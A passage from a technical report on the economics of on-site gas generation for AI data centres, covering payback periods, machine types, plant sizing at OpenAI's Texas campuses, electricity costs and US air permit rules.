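| Louisiana site, all paid use (Parekh) | $64 billion | $5.3 billion | 0.9 months |
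| Selling model output (Holbrook and colleagues) | $100 billion | $8.3 billion | 0.6 months |

The rent paid to SpaceX is the most useful row for a developer deciding what to do about a late site, because someone agreed to pay that price for running compute. At that price, an on-site power plant recovers its cost if it lets the site open two months earlier.

The cost of electricity matters little at any of these rates. Parekh quotes the energy analyst Hans Royal, who calculated that the most advanced developers could pay up to $12,791 per MWh and still earn a return, when the typical wholesale price is $50. Running a gigawatt all year at that higher price would cost at least $112 billion, so Royal's figure only holds for developers that earn about as much as SemiAnalysis's highest estimate. Anthropic's average of $18 billion leaves about $10.5 billion after the chips and the building, or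 roughly $1,000 per MWh, which is still 20 times the wholesale price.

### When the payback fails

The high estimates depend on computing capacity staying scarce. If it became plentiful, competition would push the price of model output down towards the cost of producing it. The investor Tunguz puts Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $50 million per megawatt and its compute cost at $10 million to $15 million. That cost range overlaps the December estimate of what cloud companies earn, as expected, because a developer's compute bill is a cloud company's revenue. In a well-supplied market, the payback period would therefore return to four to six months, which is still attractive when a grid connection is years away.

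The payback period also depends on how much of a site is used for training, which earns no revenue while it runs. Parekh reports that Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on running models for customers. If only a third of the Louisiana site served customers, its revenue would fall from $64 billion to about $21 billion per gigawatt, and the payback period would stretch to nearly three months. The lower revenue figure is close to Anthropic's actual average per gigawatt, which already includes its training capacity, so the high and low estimates are compatible. Training can also run on less reliable power. Pandey and colleagues point out that large GPU clusters fail often anyway, so a developer can install fewer spare generators.

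A late plant hurts the developer far more than low revenue or a heavy training load, because the developer has usually ordered its chips to arrive when the plant is due. Suppose the developer of the 1 GW site in the earlier timeline orders a $5 billion plant and its chips for month 24, when the halls are finished. The utility supplies 300 MW from month 42 and full power from month 60. Under the earlier assumptions, each gigawatt costs $6 billion a year for chips, $1.5 billion for the building and $0.5 billion for electricity. The table shows the developer's gain or loss compared with postponing the halls and chips until the grid can supply them.

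| Plant starts | Extra computing (GW-months) | At $11 billion per GW a year | At $18 billion | At $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24, on time | 31.5 | +$3 billion | +$21 billion | +$236 billion |
| Month 36 | 19.5 | −$8 billion | +$4 billion | +$137 billion |
| Month 48 | 9 | −$17 billion | −$12 billion | +$50 billion |

A company that rents out GPUs loses its entire gain from building a power plant if the plant is a little over three months late, mostly because its chips sit idle. A developer with Anthropic's average revenue would still gain from the plant unless the delay exceeded about 14 months. Project Jupiter, whose fuel cells still had no permit in December 2026, could easily be delayed longer than that. If a gigawatt is valued at $100 billion, almost any plant is worth having, which is why people who believe that figure dismiss the risk of delay.

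Once the chips have arrived, their cost no longer counts in the decision, because it is the same whether or not the developer buys a plant. At $11 billion a year, even a plant that starts in month 48 then earns about $8 billion before the grid can supply the site, which is more than the plant's price. A developer with chips in storage should therefore buy the plant, even though a developer still planning its site should not.

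### What developers chose

Large developers have moved heavily towards on-site generation. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders, about 20 GW of which came in the second quarter of 2026. The number of manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

The firm orders SemiAnalysis counted would supply about 50 GW of computing, at 1.5 GW of generators for each gigawatt of IT power, but it expected only about 3 GW of that to be running by the end of 2026. The research firm Cleanview found about 60 planned data centres with 97 GW of on-site generation, of which about 2 GW was online in August, most of it xAI's, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), by a donation-funded group that studies the industry's emissions,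 lists 177 GW of planned gas capacity. That is more than twice SemiAnalysis's count of firm orders, which suggests that much of the planned capacity has no machines on order. Projects can also fail after the generators are ordered, and some buyers already resell turbines from failed sites.

Most entries in the next table come from Holbrook and colleagues. The Ohio and Abilene entries come from Pandey and colleagues, and the Amazon entry comes from Hürriyet Daily News.

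| Developer | On-site projects | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Deal with Chevron | 2.7 GW of generators |
| | Leases from builders such as Crusoe, power included | well over 2 GW of generators |
| Google | Armstrong County, Texas | 930 MW of generators |
| | Wyoming | 900 MW of fuel cells and over 1 GW of large turbines |
| Meta | New Albany, Ohio, with the gas company Williams | two plants of 200 MW |
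| | Small engines from Enchanted Rock | 300–500 MW |
| Anthropic | Texas campus that Google guarantees | over 1.5 GW of generation |
| | Small engines from Enchanted Rock | 300–500 MW |
| OpenAI | Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW of IT power |
| | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 1.3 GW of IT power |
| | Abilene, Texas, as bridge power | 360 MW of generators |
| Amazon | Texas | 7.5 GW of generators |

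Google's entries are the most informative because SemiAnalysis describes it as historically the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, and it has more sites to choose from than most. Meta's Ohio plants show that buyers will accept harder maintenance to get power sooner. One of the plants combines five types of turbine and engine, which complicates maintenance, and Pandey and colleagues infer that Williams took whatever equipment it could get on time.

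Anthropic has used several approaches at once to secure computing capacity and power. By October 2026 it had contracted for about 15 GW of computing, of which Better Data Center Project could trace between 5.9 and 9.6 GW to particular sites. The group estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 GW, a quarter of the total it traced. The grid supplies most of the rest. Anthropic has also rented capacity that was already running from SpaceX, leased sites from former cryptocurrency miners, signed for capacity in Norway and Canada, and reportedly bought 1.7 GW of gas generators.

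### The case for slowing

The payback calculations include only the developer's own gains and costs. Neighbours, other electricity customers and lenders also have a stake, and they supply most of the arguments for building more slowly. (The proposals for pacing AI that leading labs put forward in late 2026 concern how capable models become, not how much electricity they use.)

Electricity bills are the most contested issue. Anthropic itself names two ways in which data centres can raise them. A new site may need power lines and substations whose cost the utility spreads over all its customers, and its demand tightens the market and pushes up the price that everyone pays. PJM's capacity auction shows the scale of the second effect. PJM bought 138,318 MW in its auction for 2028/29, so each rise of $10 per megawatt-day costs the region

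138,318 MW × $10 × 365 days ≈ $0.5 billion a year.

The price has risen by almost $300 since 2024/25, though data centres caused only part of the increase. The next large site would worsen the shortage but would not raise this price, which is already at its cap.

Evidence from actual bills is mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that prices in data centre regions rose 12% to 16% faster than the national average. That comparison does not separate the effect of data centres from other regional differences, such as storm damage or fuel prices. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic δεσμεύεται να καλύψει το ενεργειακό κόστος των data centers* (2026) notes that more recent industry analyses find more varied effects.

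A site's effect on the grid and on other customers' bills depends largely on whether it adds to peak demand. A customer that buys electricity all year but switches off when the grid is most strained helps pay for lines and power plants without requiring more of them. Parekh cites Royal's firm and another, Occam Edge, which argue that such customers can lower other people's bills. A site that runs at full power on the hottest afternoon adds to the need for lines and plants, which can raise those bills.

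Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised in early 2026 to cover the costs their data centres impose on other customers. Anthropic's promise, the most detailed, is to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its sites, and to estimate and cover any price rises where it cannot bring new generation online. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres, such as Colossus 1. Nobody has published a method for measuring the price effect of a single site, so outsiders cannot yet check whether a company has paid enough.

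On-site generation spares other customers the cost of new wires, but it adds to demand for gas. Anthropic told investors that competition for gas and pipeline space could raise gas prices, according to Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural para alimentar sus centros* (2026). Gas generates 40% of US electricity, so higher gas prices would still raise household bills. The plants also pollute the air nearby, which gives neighbours another reason to object.

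Local opposition is the second argument for slowing. Residents have blocked dozens of projects, and two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*. Anthropic warned investors that opponents are better organized and coordinate across jurisdictions, and that its own fame could draw their attention. Smartmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu* points out that the company's $50 billion building plan is for New York, which put large new sites on hold in July, and Texas, which can cut off power to large customers in an emergency. Generating power on site does not solve the problem if a state refuses to allow the data centre.

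A developer that slowed down might provoke fewer such bans and could use the time to win local consent. But a ban usually covers every company, so slowing down protects a developer only if its rivals do the same. Meanwhile, rivals could take the sites and turbine slots it gave up. The case for slowing down is therefore stronger for a state government or an industry agreement than for a single company.

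The third argument is that demand may fall and leave plants with no customer. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A tenant paying 10% of a $5 billion plant's cost each year would pay $0.5 billion a year. If it did not replace its chips after five years, it would still owe $7.5 billion over the remaining 15 years of a 20-year agreement.

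Turbine manufacturers have been through such a collapse. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, during a boom that rested partly on forecasts of electricity demand from the internet, and then orders collapsed. You and Bye give reasons to doubt a quick repeat. They note that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months, and they expect that sales would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. They also consider the possibility that coding tools caused a one-time jump in revenue that will fade. Anthropic itself warns investors that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026).

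If demand fell, the power plant would be a small part of the developer's loss. It makes up about a tenth of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt site, and the chips lose value much faster than the plant does. A developer worried about demand therefore has more reason to order fewer chips than to avoid on-site power. The developer could also sell the generators, which fetch high prices today, but in a slump many owners would be selling at once.

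If a data center stops buying power early, who bears the loss depends on who built the plant. Entergy, a utility, is building gas plants in Louisiana that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus over the grid. If Meta left early, Entergy's other customers could end up paying for those plants unless the contract makes Meta cover the remaining cost. With an on-site plant, the tenant, the owner and their lenders bear the loss.

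## Choosing and sizing an on-site power plant

A developer that generates its own power must choose a type of machine and then decide how many to buy. Most on-site plants burn natural gas. The machines differ in price, gas use per kilowatt-hour and start-up time, but in 2026 developers often chose by delivery date.

### How each machine works

An aeroderivative turbine keeps the core of a jet engine and adds a longer shaft, a generator and silencers. Two GE Vernova models dominate the market, the LM2500 at about 34 MW and the LM6000 at about 57 MW. Some models fit on two truck trailers because jet engines have to be light. An aeroderivative reaches full power from a cold start in five to ten minutes, which makes it good backup once a grid connection arrives. It uses gas less efficiently below full output.

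An industrial turbine works the same way but is designed for use on the ground. It runs cooler and costs less to service, but it needs more gas and takes about 20 minutes to reach full power. When used as backup, it needs batteries or diesel generators to cover those minutes. xAI rented 16 MW turbines of this type for its first Memphis site.

A combined-cycle plant uses the gas turbine's exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. This makes it 50% to 80% more efficient than a gas turbine alone. The largest plants use gas turbines of about 400 MW that weigh 300 to 500 tons and travel on special barges and rail cars. The boilers that make the steam require boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them.

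Reciprocating engines are either high-speed or medium-speed. High-speed engines run at 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions per minute and closely resemble the diesel engines that many data centres already keep for backup. Medium-speed engines run at 500 to 1,000, and many are ship engines adapted for use on land. They wear less, but they are heavy and can take ten months to install. Both kinds tolerate heat, dust and impure gas better, and lose less efficiency at 50% to 80% of full output, than many turbines. They don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, who are also in demand for building the data centre itself.

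In a fuel cell, oxygen from the air picks up an electric charge, passes through a ceramic layer and combines with hydrogen from natural gas. The reaction releases electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy packages its cells in 325 kW units that workers can install in weeks. The stacks of cells last five or six years, and replacing them makes up about 65% of the service cost. Large fuel-cell plants are also unproven. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* notes that before the AI boom, Bloom's cells generally served businesses that needed less than 10 MW. Project Jupiter's design calls for 2,462 MW.

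Solar panels with batteries need no gas or air permit. Since June 2025 Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. Google is combining solar with wind, storage and gas at a site with more than 1 GW in total (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

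Cost is the main obstacle to running a large site on solar power alone. A steady 1 MW load uses 24 MWh a day. At 25% average output, 1 MW of panels produces 6 MWh a day, so the load needs at least 4 MW of panels, plus about 16 MWh of batteries for the hours without sun. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an investment bank's yearly cost comparison, gives prices of $1,250 to $1,850 per kW for panels and $270 to $365 per kWh for batteries. At the midpoints, the equipment costs

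4,000 kW × $1,550 + 16,000 kWh × $318 ≈ $11.3 million per steady megawatt.

This excludes the extra panels and batteries that the site would need for cloudy weeks.

Pandey and colleagues supplied most of the table's prices and times in December 2025. A date in brackets marks a later figure. The unit sizes of engines and aeroderivatives come from Holbrook and colleagues in September 2026.

| Machine | Unit size | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Installation | Efficiency | Cold start to full power |
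|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months; after 2030 for new orders (Sept 2026) | 2–4 weeks | 31–33% (July 2026) | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months; after 2030 for new orders (Sept 2026) | Weeks | 31–33% (July 2026) | About 20 minutes |
| Large combined-cycle plant | About 400 MW per gas turbine | $1,450–2,100; recent quotes $2,400–2,600 (July 2026) | About six years (Nov 2026) | 24–30 months | 52–53% (July 2026) | 30 minutes or more |
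| Fast engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks if truck-mounted | About 42% (2026) | About 10 minutes |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months | No public figure found | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | $3,000–4,000 | No public figure found | Weeks | 49–57% | Not published |
| Solar with batteries | Any | About $11,300 per steady kW (July 2026) | No public figure found | 12–18 months | Burns no gas | Batteries respond at once |

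Efficiency here is the share of the gas's energy that becomes electricity. The turbine figures come from Lazard, and the table uses its figures for "peaking" plants for both kinds of small turbine. Makers often quote more than 60% for combined-cycle plants because they leave out the heat that escapes as water vapour. Holbrook and colleagues do not give separate waiting times for small and large turbines, so a buyer may get a small one sooner than the table suggests.

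The engine efficiency comes from the air permit application for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus. *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, from the Texas environmental regulator (TCEQ), lists 10.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If the planned 2,582 MW ran all year, that would be about 940 pounds per MWh. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu), so the engines would burn about 8,000 Btu for each kWh. A kWh contains 3,412 Btu, which implies an efficiency of about 43%.

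The newest public price for engines comes from Anthropic's purchase of 1.7 GW of generators. Reuters' *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* puts the price at about $3.4 billion, or $2,000 per kW, including the ability to install them. That is at the top of the December 2025 range. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal* reports that Anthropic took over Caterpillar orders from the supplier OnePWR. Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026) describes the machines as engines and says OnePWR had placed the orders two years earlier, with delivery expected within another two years.

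A whole plant takes much longer to install than one machine. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* used satellite analysis to estimate that Crusoe took 13 months from the start of land clearing to build 360 MW of turbines at Abilene. Plants also need transformers and switchgear, which Holbrook and colleagues think are becoming the tighter limit, partly because data centres use the same equipment.

### Why buyers take what they can get

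Pandey and colleagues found that buyers usually choose the maker with open delivery dates, whatever its machine's other qualities. According to a Cleanview analysis quoted in E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*, developers will use "anything they can get their hands on", including truck-mounted generators and turbines first designed for aircraft or cruise ships.

Williams' plant for Meta in Ohio has 15 industrial turbines of three models and 15 engines, with a total capacity of 306 MW to supply 200 MW. An advantage of this mix is that the engines can start quickly when a turbine stops.

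A fuel cell costs about $1,650 more per kW than an engine. At 1.5 MW of generators per megawatt of IT power, that adds about $2.5 million for each IT megawatt. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $2.7 million a month for each megawatt of running compute. At that price, fuel cells are worth the extra money if they arrive one month sooner.

Fuel efficiency matters even less. A large combined-cycle plant uses about 1,500 Btu less per kWh than an engine. At Lazard's gas price of $3.45 per million Btu, that saves a 1 GW site about $54 million a year, which is less than one day's rent at SpaceX's price.

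During 2026, orders moved from turbines to engines. Holbrook and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the turbine makers' full order books. Utilities want the same turbines but buy few engines, so engine makers can sell more of their output to data centres. Engines also run at about 600 to 700°C, so they need far less of the special alloys that slow turbine production.

Engine makers are expanding, too. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

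This account relies on SemiAnalysis's own order counts, but public deals are consistent with it. Crusoe used turbines at Abilene, then signed for about 750 MW of medium-speed engines in June 2026, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026). About 310 MW of that is only a letter of intent. Enchanted Rock applied to install 3,428 small engines totaling 1,543 MW at one Texas site, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026).

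Buyers still want turbines when they can get them. In July 2026 the developers at Abilene were seeking permission for 41 more, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026).

Other developers order a mix of technologies from the start. The power company Vistra and two partners have promised an unnamed AI lab 486 MW from such a mix near Midland, Texas, by the end of 2027. A grid connection could follow in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026).

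### Sizing the plant at Shackelford County

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County has 1.4 GW of IT power and no grid connection, so its own plant has to cover the highest demand of the year. At an average PUE of 1.2, the campus would draw 1.68 GW, but the plant has to be larger than that because cooling uses the most power on hot afternoons. Pandey and colleagues say sites in Texas typically plan for 1.4 to 1.5 times their IT power.

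Abilene, a short distance away, supports the higher figure. Crusoe describes its first two buildings there as 100 MW each, while one of its executives told S&P Global that the customer wanted 300 MW at peak. If the 100 MW figures are IT power, the ratio is 1.5. At Shackelford County this gives

1.4 GW × 1.5 = 2.1 GW, and 2,100 MW ÷ 4.25 MW ≈ 494 engines.

The plant then needs spare engines to cover those broken down or out for service. If each engine is available 95% of the time and failures are independent, the plant needs 538 engines to have at least 494 ready 99.9% of the time. Together, the 538 engines can produce about 2.29 GW.

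The real plant is close to that size. In October 2025, Oracle agreed to take 2.3 GW of Jenbacher engines from VoltaGrid, in 92 groups of 25 MW, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*. The deal covers Oracle's data centres across Texas, so other sites may receive some of the engines.

| | Engines | Capacity | Capacity ÷ IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked estimate | 538 | 2.29 GW | 1.63 |
| Oracle's order, October 2025 | 92 groups of 25 MW | 2.3 GW | 1.64 |
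| First air permit | 210 | 0.71 GW | 0.51 |
| Air permit of November 2026 | 620 | 2.58 GW | 1.84 |

Texas issued the larger permit in November, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. A permit only sets a maximum, so the extra 280 MW may never be built.

The accounts also differ on the engines. Holbrook and colleagues count more than five hundred of the J624 model at 4.25 MW each. The permit application allows at most 370 of that model, rated at 4.80 MW, and up to 250 of a smaller one rated at 3.22 MW. The average at those maximum numbers is 4.16 MW, so the estimate barely changes.

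The first permit covered 210 engines, 197 for the main supply and 13 for backup, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*. Thirteen spares would often be too few if each engine were available 95% of the time, but ample at 98%, which suggests that the owner expects availability closer to 98%. At 98%, the full campus would need only about 4% extra engines, and the rest of the ordered capacity would leave more room for hot weather or several failures at once.

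### Servicing five hundred engines

If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours and runs all year, 500 engines need

500 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 2,190 services a year,

or about 42 a week. If each service takes an engine out for a day, six engines are off at any time, just over 1% of the fleet. The work is easy to schedule, but it needs a permanent crew and a large stock of parts. The 3,428 engines planned for the Enchanted Rock site would need about 41 services a day at the same interval.

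The owner can reduce the number of services by switching off spare engines, since they add no running hours while off. But an engine that is off takes about ten minutes to reach full power. Running more engines at 80% output lets the others pick up the load when one fails, though it requires more services.

Overhauls are less frequent and more disruptive. Caterpillar gives an example schedule with work on the top of the engine at 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul at 80,000, while some Jenbacher engines need major work at 60,000. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year would need the 20,000-hour job every two and a half years, so a fleet of 500 would need 200 such jobs a year. Engines that start together are also due for overhaul together, so the owner would have to overhaul some of them early.

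A turbine plant of the same size has far fewer machines, so servicing one takes much more capacity offline. Some turbine suppliers therefore offer to swap in a replacement core while they overhaul the original.

### How much downtime buyers accept

The US grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, which leaves about six hours a year without power. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan for 99% or 99.9% availability, which allows about 88 or nine hours of downtime a year. Projects that connect to the grid later can typically plan for a tenth as much downtime. Holbrook and colleagues track more than 30 data centre designs and report a clear trend towards less backup.

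Training tolerates these outages better than a service that answers customers' requests does, though a developer with several sites can send some of those requests to its other sites.

The savings from a lower target depend on the size of the machines. The next table uses the 95% availability assumption and a peak load of 2,100 MW, with the extra capacity in brackets.

| Machine | Needed at peak | Total for 99% | Total for 99.9% |
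|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW engine | 494 | 533 (8%) | 538 (9%) |
| 34 MW aeroderivative turbine | 62 | 70 (13%) | 72 (17%) |
| 400 MW gas turbine | 6 | 8 (52%) | 9 (71%) |

Accepting 99% reliability saves five machines, or about $40 million, in a plant that uses engines. In a plant that uses 400 MW turbines, it saves one turbine, or around $800 million at $2,000 per kW. These figures exclude faults that stop many machines at once, such as a break in the gas pipeline, and spare machines do not help with those.

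Smaller plants need proportionally more spares. Suppliers often recommend N+1+1 redundancy, which keeps a plant at full output if one machine fails while another is out for service. For a 200 MW load, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW turbines, with seven running, one ready to start and one in reserve for maintenance. A buyer willing to accept some downtime during maintenance could omit the ninth turbine and save about $55 million on a $500 million plant. Turbines produce less in hot climates, where the same load might require ten or eleven.

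An engine plant saves more by leaving out separate backup generators. VoltaGrid and the data centre builder Vantage are building two plants in San Antonio with 423 MW of gas generation and 454 MW of diesel backup, according to Mitchell Williams' *Data Center/Gas-Fired Power Plant* (2026). Their Shackelford County project has only 20 diesel generators of about 1.5 MW each, for restarting the gas engines after a blackout.

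A developer could save still more by letting its chips run slower on the hottest afternoons. A plant that covered only Shackelford County's average draw of 1.68 GW would need 396 engines before spares, about 100 fewer than one that covered the peak. Leaving out those 100 engines would save almost $0.8 billion at $1,850 per kW. The developer would have to weigh that saving against the lost computing, which depends on how many hours a year are that hot.

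### Abilene: part grid, part gas

OpenAI's campus in Abilene gets power from both the grid and gas turbines. Andrew Likens of Crusoe told S&P Global in January 2026 that the utility had approved about 200 MW for the first two buildings, 100 MW less than their peak demand. Crusoe built ten turbines beside the buildings. Press accounts put the plant's capacity at 300 or 350 MW, while Cleanview puts it at 360 MW based on the permits.

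Together, the grid connection and the turbines protect those two buildings against most failures. With 200 MW from the grid, the turbines have to supply at most 100 MW, which takes three of the ten. If the grid fails, nine turbines can supply the full 300 MW in mild weather. If the whole gas plant stops, the buildings are 100 MW short at peak demand but have enough power when demand is below 200 MW.

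The plant covers a smaller share of the load as the campus grows. At 1.2 GW, it can supply at most 30%, so the grid has to deliver at least 840 MW at full load. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Crusoe's chief data centre officer said in September 2026 that the company was still waiting for more grid capacity. Likens expected the turbines to become backup once that capacity arrived.

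Oracle and OpenAI have described the plant's role differently. WTOP's *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports that Oracle called it a backup source for a campus that draws mainly on the grid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." Likens's figures support Altman's statement for the hours when demand exceeds the grid allocation, though the grid could still supply most of the energy over a year.

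Developers that later use their turbines as backup can avoid buying diesel generators. Pandey and colleagues gave Abilene as an example of a site without separate backup, but Floodlight found 62 backup diesel generators there by July 2026 and another 18 planned. Either the plan changed or the diesels serve equipment that needs power before a turbine can start.

Crusoe is building a second campus next door for Microsoft. Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW on-site plant with batteries for two buildings of 336 MW of IT power each, or 1.34 MW of generators for each megawatt of IT power. That is well below Shackelford County's 1.64. The plant would cover an average draw of about 810 MW, but not the 1,010 MW the campus would need on the hottest days if it drew 1.5 MW for each megawatt of IT power. Crusoe may expect the newer cooling system to lower the peaks, or may plan to cover the difference from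 the grid.

### What the electricity costs

Grid power is cheap partly because it comes from many old plants that are already paid off. Lazard finds that an existing combined-cycle plant costs $32 to $51 per MWh to run, while power from a new one costs $51 to $129. An on-site plant is always new, and an off-grid plant also needs its own spare generators.

The next table shows the price of the machines per unit of electricity they generate. It assumes 1.5 GW of generators and an average draw of 1.2 GW for each gigawatt of IT power, a yearly capital charge of 10%, and gas at $3.45 per million Btu. The solar row uses the cost of steady supply calculated above.

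| Machine | Price per kW | Capital per MWh | Gas per MWh | Total before maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast engine | $1,850 | $26 | $28 | $54 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | $1,850 | $26 | $37 | $63 |
| Large combined-cycle plant | $2,500 | $36 | $22 | $58 |
| Fuel cell | $3,500 | $50 | $22 | $72 |
| Solar with batteries | $11,300 | $129 | none | $129 |

The combined-cycle cost figure is too low for an off-grid site because large turbines need much more spare capacity. Serving a load that 538 engines could carry takes nine 400 MW turbines, which raises the cost to about $79 per MWh. A developer can avoid this increase by connecting the large turbines to the grid or backing them up with small machines.

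A complete plant costs more than its generators. Holbrook and colleagues' figure of about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power works out at more than $3,000 per kW of generating capacity, while the generators cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kW. Batteries explain part of the difference. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, a supplier of on-site power, said in July 2026 that its data centre customers install battery power equal to half their gas capacity on average. At Lazard's prices, two hours of storage at that ratio add about $320 per kW of gas capacity.

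Using the full plant cost and allowing $10 per MWh for maintenance, an off-grid engine plant produces electricity for

$48 (capital) + $28 (gas) + $10 (maintenance) ≈ $86 per MWh, or 8.6 cents per kWh.

A typical wholesale price for a grid customer is about $50 per MWh. In PJM's region, the capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day adds about $13 per MWh, for a total of 6.3 cents per kWh before the utility's delivery charges. On-site power costs 2.3 cents per kWh more than that, but delivery charges, which vary widely, narrow the gap. Without them, on-site power would cost a 1 GW site about $240 million more a year, which is less than three days' rent at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX.

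Higher gas prices could widen the cost gap between engine and grid power. Each rise of $1 per million Btu adds about $8 per MWh to the cost of power from engines, while grid prices rise less because some of the grid's electricity comes from other sources. In Gas Outlook (2026), the analyst Pierpont predicted a "pretty rude awakening" for developers that build off-grid gas plants, because they give up the scale and shared backup of the public grid. The cost estimate supports that criticism, though the extra cost is small at today's rents.

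Once the site is connected to the grid, the plant's capital cost no longer affects how the owner runs it. An engine costs about $38 per MWh to operate, less than the typical wholesale price, so the owner may keep it running instead of holding it as backup. An aeroderivative turbine costs about $47 per MWh to operate, so it would save money only in hours when grid power is expensive.

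## Getting permits and fuel, and running without the grid

A developer with generators on site can't run them until regulators permit their emissions and a pipeline can deliver enough gas. An off-grid plant must also keep its own voltage and frequency steady, which the grid does for everyone connected to it.

### How air permits work

The permit a gas plant needs in the United States depends on its potential to emit, which is the weight of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. For gas generators, the pollutants that usually matter are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 250 MW plant that emits 0.10 g of nitrogen oxides per kWh after exhaust treatment:

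250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 million g ≈ 241 short tons a year.

US permits use short tons of 907 kg. The plant is just under the federal threshold of 250 tons, which it would reach at 259 MW. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over xAI's turbines, quotes the Clean Air Act passage that sets this threshold.

| Potential to emit, tons a year | Permit | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
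| Below every federal line | Minor construction permit from the state or county | At least 30 days of public comment |
| 100 or more | Title V operating permit, on top of the construction permit | More monitoring and fees, but no new emission limits |
| 250 or more (100 for combined-cycle plants) | Major-source review | Best available pollution controls, air modelling and usually a year of monitoring data |
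| 100, 50, 25 or 10, depending on how polluted the area is | Nonattainment review | The lowest achievable emission rate, plus 1.1 to 1.5 tons of cuts bought from other local sources for each ton emitted |

The last row applies where the air already fails a federal standard. The threshold for nitrogen oxides is 100 tons a year in northern Virginia, 50 in Chicago, and 25 in Dallas and Houston. At 0.10 g per kWh, a plant running all year reaches 25 tons at 26 MW, so a single 34 MW turbine running all year in Dallas would need the strictest review.

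The Clean Air Act requires regulators to decide on a major-source permit within a year of receiving a complete application, but no national data exist on how long they actually take. A developer can avoid the review by accepting an enforceable cap on operating hours or fuel that keeps the plant's emissions below the major-source threshold. If the developer later wants to raise the cap, the plant must go through the full review as if it were new. The developer can also try to avoid the review by splitting the plant into smaller ones, but the regulator may count them as one source.

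Caps and splitting don't help much at the largest sites. A 1 GW site with 1.5 GW of engines or turbines would have to emit less than about 0.017 g per kWh to stay below 250 tons at full output, a sixth of the rate in the example. Fuel cells can meet that limit. Project Jupiter's planned emissions of 37 tons a year from about 2.45 GW equal 0.0016 g per kWh.

States add their own rules. Texas authorized one 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days under a standard permit that cost $900. Such a quick approval is little evidence that a project is real, because an applicant for a standard permit does not have to show that it has a tenant, financing or gas. Texas stopped issuing air permits for data centres from September to 16 November 2026, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely gets first Texas data center permit*. In Ohio, a 72.9 MW fuel-cell plant for Amazon needed both an air permit and a separate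 siting approval, and the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit.

### The federal turbine standard of January 2026

New turbines must also meet a federal limit on the concentration of nitrogen oxides in their exhaust, whatever permit the plant has. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) took effect on 15 January and covers turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. The limits below are for new turbines burning natural gas and come from EPA's fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The megawatt sizes assume 32% efficiency.

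| Turbine | Runs above 45% of capacity | Runs at 45% or less |
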